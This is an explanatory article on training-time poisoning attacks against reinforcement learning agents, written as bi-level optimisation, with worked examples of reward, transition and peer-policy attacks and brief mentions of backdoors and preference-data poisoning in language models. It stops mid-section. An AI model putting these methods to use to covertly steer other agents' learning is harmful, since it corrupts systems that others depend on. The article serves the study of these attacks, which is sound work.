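# Bi-level optimisation of training-time attacks on learning agents

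## What is a training-time attack on a learning agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent (a program that acts in some environment) learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical rewards. The agent is not told which action is right, so it tries actions, or learns from a record of earlier ones, and settles on the behaviour that seems to earn the most reward.

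In a training-time attack, also called poisoning, the attacker changes what an agent learns from, such as the rewards in a log file or the dynamics of a simulator, but not its learning algorithm. The agent under attack, the victim, still optimises correctly but learns behaviour that serves the attacker. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses one behaviour in advance, the target policy, and tries to make the victim learn it while changing the training conditions as little as possible.

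### The agent and its environment

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function R(s, a) that gives the payoff for taking action a in state s, a transition function P(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of then moving to state s′, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy assigns one action to each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability in each state.

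To compare policies one needs a single number. Mohammadi, Nöther and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit Poisoning Attacks in Two-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the normalised return,

ρ(π) = (1 − γ) · E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …],

where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards that the agent collects under π, and E stands for the expected value. The factor 1 − γ only sets the scale: an agent that collects 1 at every step has a return of 1, whatever the discount factor. The value function V(s) is the same discounted sum without the scaling, for an agent that starts in state s. The Q-value Q(s, a) is that sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows the policy afterwards. A policy is optimal if, in every state, its own action has the highest Q-value.

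The occupancy measure μ(s) is the discounted share of time that a policy spends in state s:

μ(s) = (1 − γ) · Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ · Pr(sₜ = s).

The shares μ(s) add up to 1, and for a deterministic policy the return is the sum of the rewards weighted by them, ρ(π) = Σₛ μ(s) · R(s, π(s)). Here μ describes where the agent spends its time, and R describes what it earns there. An attacker who changes the rewards alters only R, while one who changes the transitions alters μ.

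Ma, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control*, give an example small enough to work by hand. There are two states, A and B, and two actions. Staying in the current state earns a reward of 1, moving to the other state earns 0, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The table compares the four deterministic policies for an agent that starts in A. Its last column relates to the attack described below.

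| Policy | μ(A) | μ(B) | Return, original rewards | Return, poisoned rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in both states | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Stay in A, move in B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Move in A, stay in B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Move in both states | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0 | 1 |

Under the original rewards, staying in A and moving in B does as well as staying everywhere, but only because an agent that starts in A and stays there never sees B. Two policies that differ only in states the agent never reaches have the same return. *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) avoids this problem by assuming an ergodic environment, in which the agent visits every state whatever its policy. Mohammadi and colleagues drop that assumption and require only that the victim match the target policy in the states it visits.

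Now let the target policy be to move in both states. Ma and colleagues computed the smallest change to the four logged rewards that makes the Q-value of moving exceed that of staying by 1. The new reward is 0 for staying and 1 for moving. Each reward changes by 1, so the size of the change, measured as a Euclidean distance, is √4 = 2. On the clean data, staying had a Q-value of 10 and moving had 9, and the attack swaps these values. The victim still correctly finds the best policy for the data it has.

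Changing an agent's rewards is a poisoning attack when the aim is a different optimal policy. Engineers also change rewards to make an agent learn the same optimal policy faster, which is called reward shaping. Ma and colleagues applied a standard form of shaping to the same example, after which the reward was 0 for staying and −1 for moving. The agent still learned to stay, and it needed only one round of computation to do so.

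### Training time and test time

An attacker can also wait until training is over. Ma and colleagues contrast poisoning with a well-known test-time attack on an agent that plays the video game Pong with a finished policy. The attacker alters pixels in the game's image so that the agent mistakes it for another state and moves down instead of up. This attack leaves the policy, a function from states to actions, unchanged, whereas poisoning alters it, so the behaviour continues after the attacker has gone.

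Some attacks require action at both training time and test time. In a backdoor attack, the attacker hides a trigger in the model during training and activates it later. A recent survey, *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), classifies backdoors and harmful fine-tuning as training-time attacks, and prompts that bypass a language model's restrictions as inference-time (test-time) attacks. It adds a deployment-time category for attacks on updates, configurations and the points where a system connects to others.

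Attacks also differ in their aim. An untargeted attack only has to make the victim worse at its job, while a targeted attack has to produce a particular result, which in reinforcement learning is a whole policy. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training-time attackers as wanting a chosen policy and test-time attackers as wanting poor performance. That fits much of the literature on agents, but attackers can pursue either aim at either time. The Pong attacker tries to force a specific action at test time, and the earliest work on support vector machines, discussed below, used untargeted attacks at training time.

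The victim of a targeted attack can still appear to work normally. In one experiment by Ma and colleagues, a simulated vehicle learns from clean data to drive to the origin of a plane and stop. After the attack, it drives just as competently to a point one unit away. In the two-state example, the victim earns a return of 1 on both the clean and the poisoned data, so the attack can't be detected from its training score.

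### Where an attacker could get in

The form of the attack depends on how the victim learns. Rakhsha and colleagues consider an agent that plans offline from a model of the environment and one that learns online from experience. Against the offline planner, the attacker corrupts the model before planning starts, for example by supplying a tampered simulator. Against the online learner, the attacker replaces rewards or next states at each step. Whether it is more natural to tamper with rewards or transitions depends on the application. In inventory management, supply and demand drive the transitions, so someone who can influence the market can influence what the agent learns without changing its rewards.

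An attacker can also tamper with logged data. In Ma and colleagues' work, the attack succeeds by changing only the rewards in a data set, leaving the recorded states and actions intact. Write access to a database is a lot to assume, but an attacker may not need it. Biggio, Nelson and Laskov pointed out in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) that an attacker who cannot access the existing data can often contribute new data, for instance to the web repositories and decoy machines from which security firms collect malware samples.

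The reward signal may be vulnerable to attack on its way to the learner. In *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, Jun and colleagues (2018) had in mind large recommendation-style systems, where separate modules choose an action, collect the reward and update the policy. An attacker can interfere when the system matches a reward to the action that produced it, or when it sends the pair to the next module.

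An attacker cannot use these methods if the reward is internal to the victim or the environment is too complex to alter directly. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore study an attacker who controls a second agent in the same environment, called a peer, and changes only the peer's behaviour while the victim trains or while its data is being collected.

Language models give attackers more openings because their training has several stages. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) counts pre-training, fine-tuning and preference alignment as separate attack surfaces. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an experiment by Fu and colleagues in which poisoning as little as 0.01% of the preference data measurably shifted a model's behaviour, though this is a much weaker effect than making the model follow a policy the attacker chose. Larger models were not reliably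 protected. The survey also describes work by Bowen and colleagues in which text planted in the environment misleads a teacher agent while it records its work, and a student agent trained on those records picks up the resulting behaviour.

It is less clear how often an attacker would have such access. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks* notes that interfering with training is not always feasible, and the experiments on reinforcement learners discussed here assume the access and simulate what follows.

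### Origins in supervised learning

Zhao and colleagues credit Barreno and colleagues with introducing poisoning attacks. Later work on agents repeatedly cites an experiment by Biggio and colleagues on support vector machines, which separate two classes of data with as wide a gap as possible. The attacker adds one training point with a wrong label, calculates how moving the point slightly would change the classifier's boundary, and moves the point in the direction that raises the error. On pairs of handwritten digits, with 100 training images, one such point raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A randomly chosen mislabelled image did much less harm. The attacker knows both the algorithm and the training data. Biggio and colleagues call knowledge of the training data generally unrealistic and present the result as a worst case.

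Their attacker wanted errors of any sort. *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners* (Mei and Zhu, 2015) lets the attacker pursue a specific goal. Mei and Zhu's attacker minimises the sum of a risk, such as the distance between the model the victim learns and the model the attacker wants, and an effort, which measures how far the altered data depart from the original. Because the victim learns by solving its own optimisation problem, the attacker's problem contains the victim's.

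The form of an attack depends largely on how the attacker's effort is measured. One example uses a century of records of how many days a year Lake Mendota, in the American Midwest, stays frozen. A line fitted to these records slopes downwards, a sign of warming, and the attacker wants to hide the slope. The best attack spreads small changes over the records if effort is the sum of squared changes, but alters a single year if effort is the sum of absolute changes.

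Mei and Zhu took this framework from machine teaching, in which a teacher who knows how a student learns designs the best lesson for teaching one particular idea. The same mathematics applies when the teacher is an attacker and the student is a learning program.

Researchers next attacked bandit algorithms, which choose repeatedly among a few options, or arms, and see only the reward of the arm they chose. Jun and colleagues studied an attacker who subtracts some amount from each reward before the learner sees it, so that the learner pulls the attacker's chosen arm very often while the total interference stays small. If the arms are medical treatments, the attacker can promote or suppress one of them. Attacking a learner in an MDP is different because, unlike in a bandit, there are states and the learner's actions affect which ones it faces next. The attacker therefore has to make the target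 action best in every relevant state, with all later consequences included. Ma and colleagues extended reward attacks to MDPs for learners that work from a fixed data set, and Rakhsha and colleagues extended the attack from rewards to transitions.

### Policy teaching

In reinforcement learning, the mathematics predates the attack on support vector machines and was used for a benign purpose. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Enabling Environment Design via Active Indirect Elicitation*, start from a teacher who wants a student to form good study habits and an online shop that wants its customers to write reviews. Neither can dictate the other party's behaviour, but both can offer incentives. In policy teaching, as they call it, an interested party adds an incentive Δ(s) to the agent's own reward R in each state, and the agent then acts optimally under R + Δ.

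When the interested party knows the agent's rewards, it can choose incentives by solving a linear program, which standard software handles easily. The program minimises the discounted total of the incentives the agent collects while following the desired policy. The constraints require that every action of that policy beat its alternatives by a small margin ε, that the incentives stay within a budget, and that no incentive be negative ("no punishments").

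Without the last two constraints, and with the incentives measured by the distance between old and new rewards, this is very nearly the reward-poisoning problem. The two-state example shows how much the remaining differences matter. If the interested party can attach incentives to actions but cannot lower the reward for staying, it must add 2 to the reward for every move to make the target policy best by the same margin of 1. The added rewards come to a discounted total of 20, and the new rewards lie at a distance of 2.83 from the old ones. The attacker, who can also lower rewards, needed a distance of only 2. If incentives attach only to states, as in Zhang and Parkes's basic model, some policies cannot be induced at all. For example, no reward makes staying in both states strictly best, because if A were worth more than B, an agent in B would do better to move.

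Rakhsha and colleagues state that poisoning is mathematically equivalent to machine teaching with an adversary as the teacher. In *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022) interpret the cost term either as money the teacher wants to save or as a measure of an attack's stealth. The terms "teaching" and "poisoning" also appear together, as in the title of *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025).

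A teacher often does not know the agent's rewards. Zhang and Parkes have the teacher guess them, offer the incentives that would work if the guess were right, and observe what the agent does. If the agent acts differently than intended, its behaviour rules out the guess and many other reward functions. *Policy Teaching Through Reward Function Learning* (Zhang, Parkes and Chen, 2009) gives conditions under which the number of rounds grows only logarithmically, and extends the method to teachers who see only part of the agent's behaviour or care about only part of its policy.

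The discussion so far assumes that the teacher has already chosen a policy. *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation* (Zhang and Parkes, 2008) instead considers a teacher who wants the most valuable policy that the budget allows. This problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. Banihashem and colleagues found that even an approximately optimal change to the rewards is NP-hard to find when the designer only wants the agent to avoid certain actions in certain states. This is because the number of acceptable policies can grow exponentially with the number of states.

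## How is the attack written as a bi-level programme?

An attacker who has chosen a target policy must still find the lowest-effort way to make the victim learn it. As in Mei and Zhu's framework, the attacker's optimisation problem contains the victim's, which makes it a bi-level programme.

### The two levels

Solla and Royset (2026), in *Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem*, work with the following general form. There is an upper-level variable x and a lower-level variable y, and the task is to

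minimise f(x, y), subject to y ∈ Y(x),

where Y(x) is the set of all y that minimise a second function for that particular x. Such programmes are hard largely because Y(x) is unstable: a small change in x can make the best y jump to a quite different value.

In a poisoning attack, x is whatever the attacker controls (rewards, transitions or the behaviour of a peer) and y is the victim's policy. Ma and colleagues wrote their attack on logged rewards this way. Their victim first fits a model of the environment to the data and then plans in that model, so the attacker's programme contains two lower-level problems, a regression and a planning problem. Mohammadi and colleagues leave aside how the victim learns and use a shorter template:

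minimise Cost(x, x⁰), subject to Opt_ε(x) ⊆ Π†(x).

Here x⁰ stands for the conditions before the attack. For Mohammadi and colleagues x is the peer's policy and x⁰ its default policy, while Banihashem and colleagues write the attack on rewards in the same form, with a reward function as x. The set Opt_ε(x) contains every deterministic policy π whose return under x is less than ε below the best one:

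ρ(π) > max ρ − ε.

The set Π†(x) contains every policy that chooses the same actions as the target policy π† in the states that π† visits under x. The ⊆ constraint requires every near-optimal policy to belong to this set, so the victim behaves like the target policy whichever near-optimal policy it ends up with.

For a positive ε, the constraint is equivalent to a list of inequalities, one for each deterministic policy π outside Π†(x):

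ρ(π†) ≥ ρ(π) + ε.

The victim's best policy is itself near-optimal, so it must agree with the target policy in every state the target policy visits. The two policies therefore have the same return, and every policy outside Π†(x) must fall short of that return by at least ε. These inequalities replace the inner optimisation because the attacker can check them without running the victim's learning algorithm. There can be many inequalities, since 20 states and two actions already give more than a million deterministic policies. In an ergodic environment, however, the attacker only needs to check the neighbour policies, which differ from the target policy in one state.

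### Measuring the change

An attack may alter many rewards or probabilities at once, so the attacker needs a single number to measure its size. The usual choice is an ℓp norm, which raises the size of each change to the power p, adds up the results and takes the p-th root. With p = 1 the norm is the total size of the changes, with p = 2 it is the Euclidean distance, and as p goes to infinity it approaches the size of the largest change.

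As with the Lake Mendota records, the choice of measure affects which attack is cheapest. In the two-state example, these two attacks both give moving a lead of 1 over staying:

| Change to the rewards | p = 1 | p = 2 | p = ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower both rewards for staying by 1, raise both for moving by 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Raise both rewards for moving by 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |

An attacker who measures the total change (p = 1) has no reason to prefer concentrating the change or spreading it out, but one who uses a larger p will spread it out.

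Rakhsha and colleagues allow the attacker to change rewards and transitions together. They give the reward change and the change in transition probabilities separate weights, add the two weighted amounts for each state and action, and take the norm of the results. Letting one weight go to infinity rules out that kind of change. They choose the norm to suit the setting. The largest change is the common measure against an offline planner, while the sum over time is more relevant against an online learner.

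For an attacker who controls a peer, the cost compares two policies:

Cost(π₁, π₁⁰) = ( Σₛ ( Σₐ |π₁(s, a) − π₁⁰(s, a)| )ᵖ )^(1/p),

where π₁ is the peer's policy under attack and π₁⁰ its default policy. The inner sum measures how far the peer departs from its default in one state. It is 0 if the action probabilities are the same and 2 if the two policies have no action in common. The outer sum combines the states. This is the standard (1, p) norm. Mohammadi and colleagues print the exponents p and 1/p the other way round in their problem statement, but their algorithm uses the standard norm. The printed order would favour attacks concentrated in a few states when p is large, which is the opposite of what the norm does.

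Rakhsha and colleagues say the attacker keeps the change small to avoid detection, and Mohammadi and colleagues give the same reason. But neither programme contains a detector. The norm measures how much the poisoned conditions differ from the original ones, and whether anyone would notice the difference depends on what the defender monitors.

### A one-shot game

Mohammadi and colleagues illustrate their setting with a single-move game. The peer plays a or b, and the victim plays a, b or no-op (doing nothing). The victim earns 1 if its action matches the peer's, r (between 0 and 1) if it plays no-op, and 0 otherwise. By default the peer always plays a, so the victim's best response is a. The attacker controls the peer and wants the victim to play no-op.

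Let q be the probability that the peer plays a. The victim then expects q from playing a, 1 − q from playing b, and r from no-op. For no-op to be best by the margin ε, two inequalities must hold:

r ≥ q + ε and r ≥ (1 − q) + ε.

So q has to lie between 1 − r + ε and r − ε. Such a q exists only if the lower end of this range does not exceed the upper end, which gives the feasibility condition

r ≥ 0.5 + ε.

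The victim gains least from trying to match the peer when the peer chooses between a and b with a fair coin. Playing either action then earns the victim 0.5 on average, so the reward for no-op must exceed 0.5 by ε.

The attack cost is |q − 1| + |(1 − q) − 0| = 2(1 − q), and the exponent p has no effect because there is only one state. The minimum-cost attack therefore uses the largest q in the range, q = r − ε, which gives a cost of 2(1 − r + ε). For r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1, the peer plays a with probability 0.6, and the attack cost is 0.8.

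| Probability q that the peer plays a | Victim's return from a | Return from b | Return from no-op | Lead of no-op | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (default) | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.7 | −0.3 | 2 |

Each extra 0.1 of margin adds 0.2 to the attack cost, up to a margin of 0.2, above which no attack exists. The peer also has to randomise, because if it always played the same action, the victim could match it and earn 1. An attacker who could change the victim's rewards would face neither limit and could raise r to 1 + ε.

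The victim earns 0.7 during the attack. If the peer later returns to its default and the victim keeps playing no-op, the victim still earns 0.7, although it could earn 1 by playing action a.

Attacks with the same cost can differ in how easy they are to detect. The default policy in this game never plays b, so a defender who knows this can tell that something has changed after seeing b once. If the default policy had mixed the two actions, an attack with the same cost of 0.8 would be detectable only from how often each action occurs.

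### Ties and imperfect learners

At q = 0.7 the victim earns 0.7 from either a or no-op, so whether the attack counts as a success depends on how ties are treated. In the general form above, Solla and Royset minimise f over x and y together, so if several values of y are equally good at the lower level, the one that is best for the upper level counts. This is the optimistic treatment of ties. An optimistic attacker would stop at q = 0.7, with an attack cost of 0.6. But the victim loses nothing by continuing to play a, and if it does, the attacker has incurred that cost without changing the victim's behaviour.

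The pessimistic treatment assumes the worst response instead. Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, study it for Stackelberg games, in which a leader moves first and one or more followers respond. They warn that a leader who counts on a favourable response may do very badly if the followers choose another. They find optimism more reasonable with a single follower, since an indifferent follower might as well choose the response the leader prefers. An attacker has little reason to rely on this, because a learning algorithm may break ties according to its starting values or the order of its experience, and the attacker may know neither. The constraint Opt_ε(x) ⊆ Π†(x) is pessimistic because it applies to every near-optimal policy, including those that tie for best.

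Ruling out exact ties by requiring only that no-op be strictly better than a would leave no minimum-cost attack. Setting q = 0.69 would work, but q = 0.699 would lower the cost and q = 0.6999 would lower it further, so the cost would approach 0.6 without ever reaching it. Ma and colleagues solved this problem by requiring a fixed margin ε > 0. In the two-state example with the Euclidean cost, the margin raises the minimum cost to 1 + ε, so their choice of ε = 1 doubles a cost that could otherwise be brought as close to 1 as the attacker liked.

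The strict inequality in the definition of Opt_ε(x) matters for the same reason. At q = 0.6, playing a earns exactly 0.1 less than the best response, so a does not count as near-optimal and the attack succeeds. With ≥ instead of >, the attack would fail at q = 0.6 but succeed at any slightly smaller q, so again there would be no optimal attack. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, construct a game in which this substitution leaves the leader without a best strategy.

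The strict inequality makes the constraint trivial at ε = 0, which Mohammadi and colleagues formally allow. No policy has a return strictly above the maximum, so Opt₀(x) is empty and the constraint holds even if the attacker does nothing. Banihashem and colleagues avoid this by requiring a positive ε, and Gan and colleagues by defining the zero case separately.

Besides ties, the margin takes care of victims that do not learn perfectly. A victim that stops once its return is less than 0.1 below the best might settle on a if q = 0.65, since a then earns only 0.05 less than no-op. At q = 0.6 it can't. Rakhsha and colleagues derive a similar guarantee for online learners, which may never settle on a single policy. For a learner that maximises its average reward over T steps,

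expected share of steps off target ≤ μ_max / (ε · T) · (expected regret + 2 · max |V|).

Regret is the reward the learner misses compared with always following the best policy, and V is the value function of the target policy. The factor μ_max is the largest share of time that a neighbour policy spends in the state where it differs from the target policy. Each off-target step reduces the learner's expected long-run reward by at least ε/μ_max, so a learner with little regret can't have made many such steps. The regret of standard algorithms grows more slowly than T, so the share of off-target steps goes to zero. Doubling ε halves the bound if the other quantities stay the same.

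Margins from different papers are not always comparable. Ma and colleagues require a lead in Q-values in every state, whereas Rakhsha and colleagues and Mohammadi and colleagues require a lead in return. The return lead over a neighbour policy equals the Q-value lead in the state where the neighbour differs from the target policy, multiplied by the share of time the neighbour spends in that state. In the two-state example, the policy that moves in A and stays in B spends 0.9 of its time in B, so a Q-value lead of 1 becomes a return lead of 0.9, which is the difference between the returns of 1 and 0.1 under the poisoned rewards.

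*When Can You Poison Rewards?* (Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reverses the programme by limiting the changes the attacker may make and maximising the margin. If the maximum margin is positive, the attacker can make the target policy strictly best. If it is zero, the target policy can do no better than tie, and if it is negative, some other action always remains better.

### States the target policy never visits

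The constraint does not cover what the victim would do in states that the target policy never reaches. Without this exemption, many attack problems would have no solution. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in A and stays there earns the same whatever it would do in B, so no change to the rewards could make the policy of staying in both states strictly better than every other policy. With the exemption, policies that differ only in B count as the same behaviour. Under the original rewards, the target behaviour has a return of 1 and the next best behaviour has 0.9, so the constraint already holds for any ε up to 0.1.

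Rakhsha and colleagues need no exemption for unvisited states because their environment is ergodic. Ma and colleagues also use no exemption, since Q-values are defined even for states the agent never reaches. Their attacker may therefore have to make changes to control the victim's behaviour in states the victim will never see. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues compare Q-values only in the states that the target policy visits.

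When the attacker controls a peer, the peer's behaviour can affect which states the target policy visits, so Π†(x) depends on x. This also leaves a gap in the guarantee, because if the peer returns to its default after training, the victim may reach states that the target policy never visited during the attack, where the constraint does not determine its actions. The constraint still applies to states with a tiny but positive share of visits, though Banihashem and colleagues suggest that in practice one could exempt states below some small threshold.

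### How the attack differs from a Stackelberg game

The attacker moves first and the victim responds, as in a Stackelberg game. A Stackelberg leader chooses a strategy to maximise a payoff that depends on both players' actions, whereas the attacker in the template gets no payoff from the victim's behaviour. Forcing the target policy is a constraint, and the attacker minimises only the cost of departing from the default.

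Rewriting the one-shot game as a Stackelberg game shows the difference. The peer, as leader, receives a payoff of −2 whenever it plays b, which reproduces the cost 2(1 − q), and a bonus W whenever the victim plays no-op. If the leader wants to secure the bonus against any response within 0.1 of the best, the minimum cost is 0.8. It would therefore keep the default if W = 0.5 and attack if W = 1. The attacker in the template attacks whenever an attack exists, regardless of the cost.

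The template can have no solution. With r = 0.55 and ε = 0.1, for instance, no behaviour of the peer makes no-op best by the required margin. A Stackelberg leader would still have a best strategy, even if it is only to do nothing. Gan and colleagues prove that when the leader plans for the worst near-optimal response, every game with finitely many actions has an equilibrium, provided the definition uses the strict inequality.

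Gan and colleagues also bound the loss from this caution. They define the inducibility gap Δ of a game as the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen follower action best. In the one-shot game with r = 0.7, the peer can make a or b best by 0.3 but no-op only by 0.2, so Δ = 0.2. For payoffs between 0 and 1, a leader who guards against responses up to δ short of the best loses at most δ/Δ compared with an optimistic leader, provided that δ is smaller than Δ. The loss therefore vanishes as δ goes to zero, but it may not when Δ = 0, as in the one-shot game with r = 0.5. There, an optimistic attacker can toss a fair coin and hope that the victim breaks the three-way tie in favour of no-op, while a pessimistic attacker has no attack for any positive ε.

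Results about one kind of problem don't necessarily apply to the other. An optimistic Stackelberg equilibrium is tractable to compute in a game given by a payoff table, but Gan and colleagues show that even approximating the cautious version closely is NP-hard. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that the known hardness results for Stackelberg games with many states don't directly cover their attack, because its cost is not a reward function and its goal is a hard constraint. They therefore proved hardness separately, using ideas from the earlier proofs.

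### Trading cost against success

A hard constraint is awkward for neural networks, which learn by making small improvements to a single objective. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore also study a weighted programme, which they solve by training the attacker's policy and a model of the victim in turn:

minimise L(π₁, π₁⁰) + λ · [ max ρ − ρ(π†) ].

The first term, L, penalises the peer for departing from its default policy. The bracketed term is the return the victim would give up by following the target policy instead of its best response. λ sets how much weight the attacker gives to closing this gap. This version also allows the target policy to be stochastic.

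In the one-shot game, replacing the hard constraint with a penalty loses the margin. With L = 2(1 − q) and r = 0.7, the objective is 2(1 − q) + λ(q − 0.7) when q is at least 0.7. If λ is below 2, the attacker's best choice is to leave the peer alone. If λ is above 2, the best choice is q = 0.7, however large λ becomes, because the penalty is already zero there and can't fall further. That choice produces the exact tie that the hard constraint rules out. No value of λ gives the attack at q = 0.6 with its margin of 0.1.

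For a deterministic default policy, Mohammadi and colleagues actually use the cross-entropy as L, which in this game is −ln q. The attacker's choice then changes more gradually. At λ = 1.25 the best q is 0.8, so the attacker incurs a penalty for changing the peer's behaviour even though the victim's best response is still a. In an environment with many states, a partial change could at least change the victim's best response in some of them.

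Penalties can preserve the pessimistic treatment of ties if they enter the problem differently. Li and colleagues let the followers choose the response that is worst for the leader, but penalise them by λ times a measure of how far that response is from an equilibrium. As λ grows, the leader's value rises to the value of the problem in which the followers must respond almost optimally. In the one-shot game with the bonus W and a large λ, the peer chooses q = 0.7 − W/λ under this kind of penalty. No-op then has a lead of W/λ over a, which shrinks as λ grows but never disappears.

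The role of λ varies between papers. Banihashem and colleagues keep the hard constraint and use λ to weigh the cost against the victim's performance under its original rewards, rather than against success, because their designer wants the agent to perform well. *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (2026) has no target policy. Its attacker alters the transitions the victim learns from to lower the victim's return in the real environment. λ multiplies the deviation from the original transitions, so a larger λ makes the attack more restrained, whereas in the weighted programme of Mohammadi and colleagues it makes the attack more aggressive.

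## What does it cost to steer a victim by changing its rewards or transitions?

The attacker's constraint contains one inequality for each alternative to the target policy, which makes |A|^|S| − 1 inequalities for |S| states and |A| actions. With 100 states and two actions, that is about 10³⁰, far more than any solver can handle, so the attacker needs to shorten the list before looking for the minimum-cost attack.

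### Checking only the neighbours

Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) showed in *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* that, in an ergodic environment, the target policy beats every other deterministic policy by at least ε exactly when it beats every neighbour policy by at least ε. A neighbour changes the action in one state, so there are only |S|(|A| − 1) inequalities to check. With 100 states and two actions, that means 100 inequalities instead of about 10³⁰. The conference paper covers victims that maximise average reward per step, and the longer journal version extends the result to discounted returns.

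The proof uses an identity that compares any two policies π and π′:

ρ(π) − ρ(π′) = Σₛ μ′(s) · [Q(s, π(s)) − Q(s, π′(s))],

where μ′ is the occupancy measure of π′ and Q stands for the Q-values of π. The bracket measures how much an agent loses by taking the action of π′ once and then returning to π. Weighting these losses by the time that π′ spends in each state gives the whole difference in return. If π is the target policy π† and π′ is the neighbour that plays a in state s, only one term remains:

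ρ(π†) − ρ(neighbour) = μ(s) · [Q(s, π†(s)) − Q(s, a)],

where μ(s) is the neighbour's share of time in s.

Suppose the target policy beats all its neighbours by ε. Since μ(s) is positive in an ergodic environment, the target action must have the highest Q-value in every state. For any other policy, the sum in the identity then has no negative terms and at least one positive term, so the target policy is the only optimal one.

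The margin must also hold for policies that differ from the target in several states. A policy that differs in k states earns less than the target, so by the identity with the roles reversed, there is at least one state where switching to the target action raises its return. After that switch, the policy differs in k − 1 states. Repeating this step leads to a policy that differs in only one state and earns more than the original. That policy is a neighbour of the target, so it falls short by at least ε, and the original policy does too.

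The neighbour test is too strict when the environment is not ergodic, because a neighbour that differs only in a state the target policy never visits always scores the same as the target policy. Mohammadi and colleagues therefore had to adapt the lemma for an attacker who controls only a peer of the victim.

### Changing only the rewards

If the transitions stay the same, the occupancy measures do too, so the attacker can calculate them once in advance. Every return is then a sum of rewards with known weights, which makes each inequality linear in the new rewards. Minimising a norm under linear inequalities is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global and standard software finds the attack that minimises the norm.

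An attack always exists if rewards can take any value. The attacker can leave the rewards for target actions as they are and lower the reward for every other action until the corresponding neighbour policy falls ε short. The necessary reduction is

χ(s, a) = max{0, ρ(neighbour) − ρ(π†) + ε} / μ(s).

The numerator is the amount by which the neighbour's return must fall, which is its lead over the target policy plus the margin. Dividing by μ(s) converts this amount into the required change in reward. An agent collects R(s, a) only while it is in s, so lowering R(s, a) by 1 lowers the neighbour's return by μ(s). The less time the neighbour spends in s, the larger the change must be. If the neighbour's return is already at least ε below the target policy's, χ is 0 and the attacker changes nothing.

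Subtracting χ from the rewards is the cheapest attack that spares the target actions, whichever norm measures the cost. This is because the reward for a non-target action affects only one neighbour, so the attacker can minimise each change separately. An attacker who may also raise the rewards for target actions can often do better. Rakhsha and colleagues prove that the minimum cost lies within these bounds:

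(α/2) · max χ ≤ minimum attack cost ≤ ‖χ‖ₚ.

The upper bound is the cost of the attack just described. The lower bound follows from how far a reward change can move Q-values. In some state, the attack has to shift the difference between two Q-values by at least max χ. If no reward changes by more than d, the difference shifts by at most 2d/α, with the factor of 2 because the attacker can raise one reward and lower another. Here α is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions of any two state-action pairs. If α = 1, every choice leads to the same distribution over next states, so a changed reward affects the difference only through the immediate reward. If α is small, a choice can affect which states the agent visits long afterwards, so small changes to many rewards may add up.

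In the one-shot game, let the peer always play a, and let r = 0.7 and ε = 0.1 as before. Action a then leads no-op, the target action, by 0.3, so χ(a) = 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4, while b is already far enough behind and χ(b) = 0. There is only one state, so α = 1. The largest single reward change must therefore lie between 0.2 and 0.4, and both ends of that range correspond to an actual attack:

| Attack | New reward for a | New reward for no-op | Largest change (p = ∞) | Total change (p = 1) |
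|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rewards may change | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| The reward for no-op must stay | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

Sparing the target action doubles the cost if the attacker counts the largest change, but costs nothing extra if the attacker counts the total.

The bounds are usually much further apart. In the four-state environment that Rakhsha and colleagues simulated, each action leads to its intended state with probability 0.9 and otherwise to a random state, which gives α = 0.1. For p = ∞, the lower bound is then a twentieth of the upper bound. To find the actual cost, an attacker has to solve the convex problem, which is quick. The bounds are more useful for showing what raises the cost of forcing a target policy: neighbours with a large lead, a wide margin, and states that the neighbours rarely visit.

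### Poisoning a data set

Ma and colleagues study an attacker who changes rewards in a data set rather than in the environment. In the tabular version, where states and actions are few enough to list, the victim estimates transition probabilities by counting and rewards by averaging. The data must contain every state-action pair at least once. Since the averages are linear in the recorded rewards, the attack is again a convex problem.

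Ma and colleagues prove that an attack exists for every target policy by working backwards from Q-values to rewards. For given transitions, each table of Q-values belongs to exactly one reward function. The attacker can therefore choose a table that gives every target action the value ε and every other action 0, and then calculate the rewards that produce it. These are (1 − γ)ε for target actions and −γε for all others. This attack always works, but it may change the rewards far more than necessary.

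The bounds on the minimum cost resemble those above:

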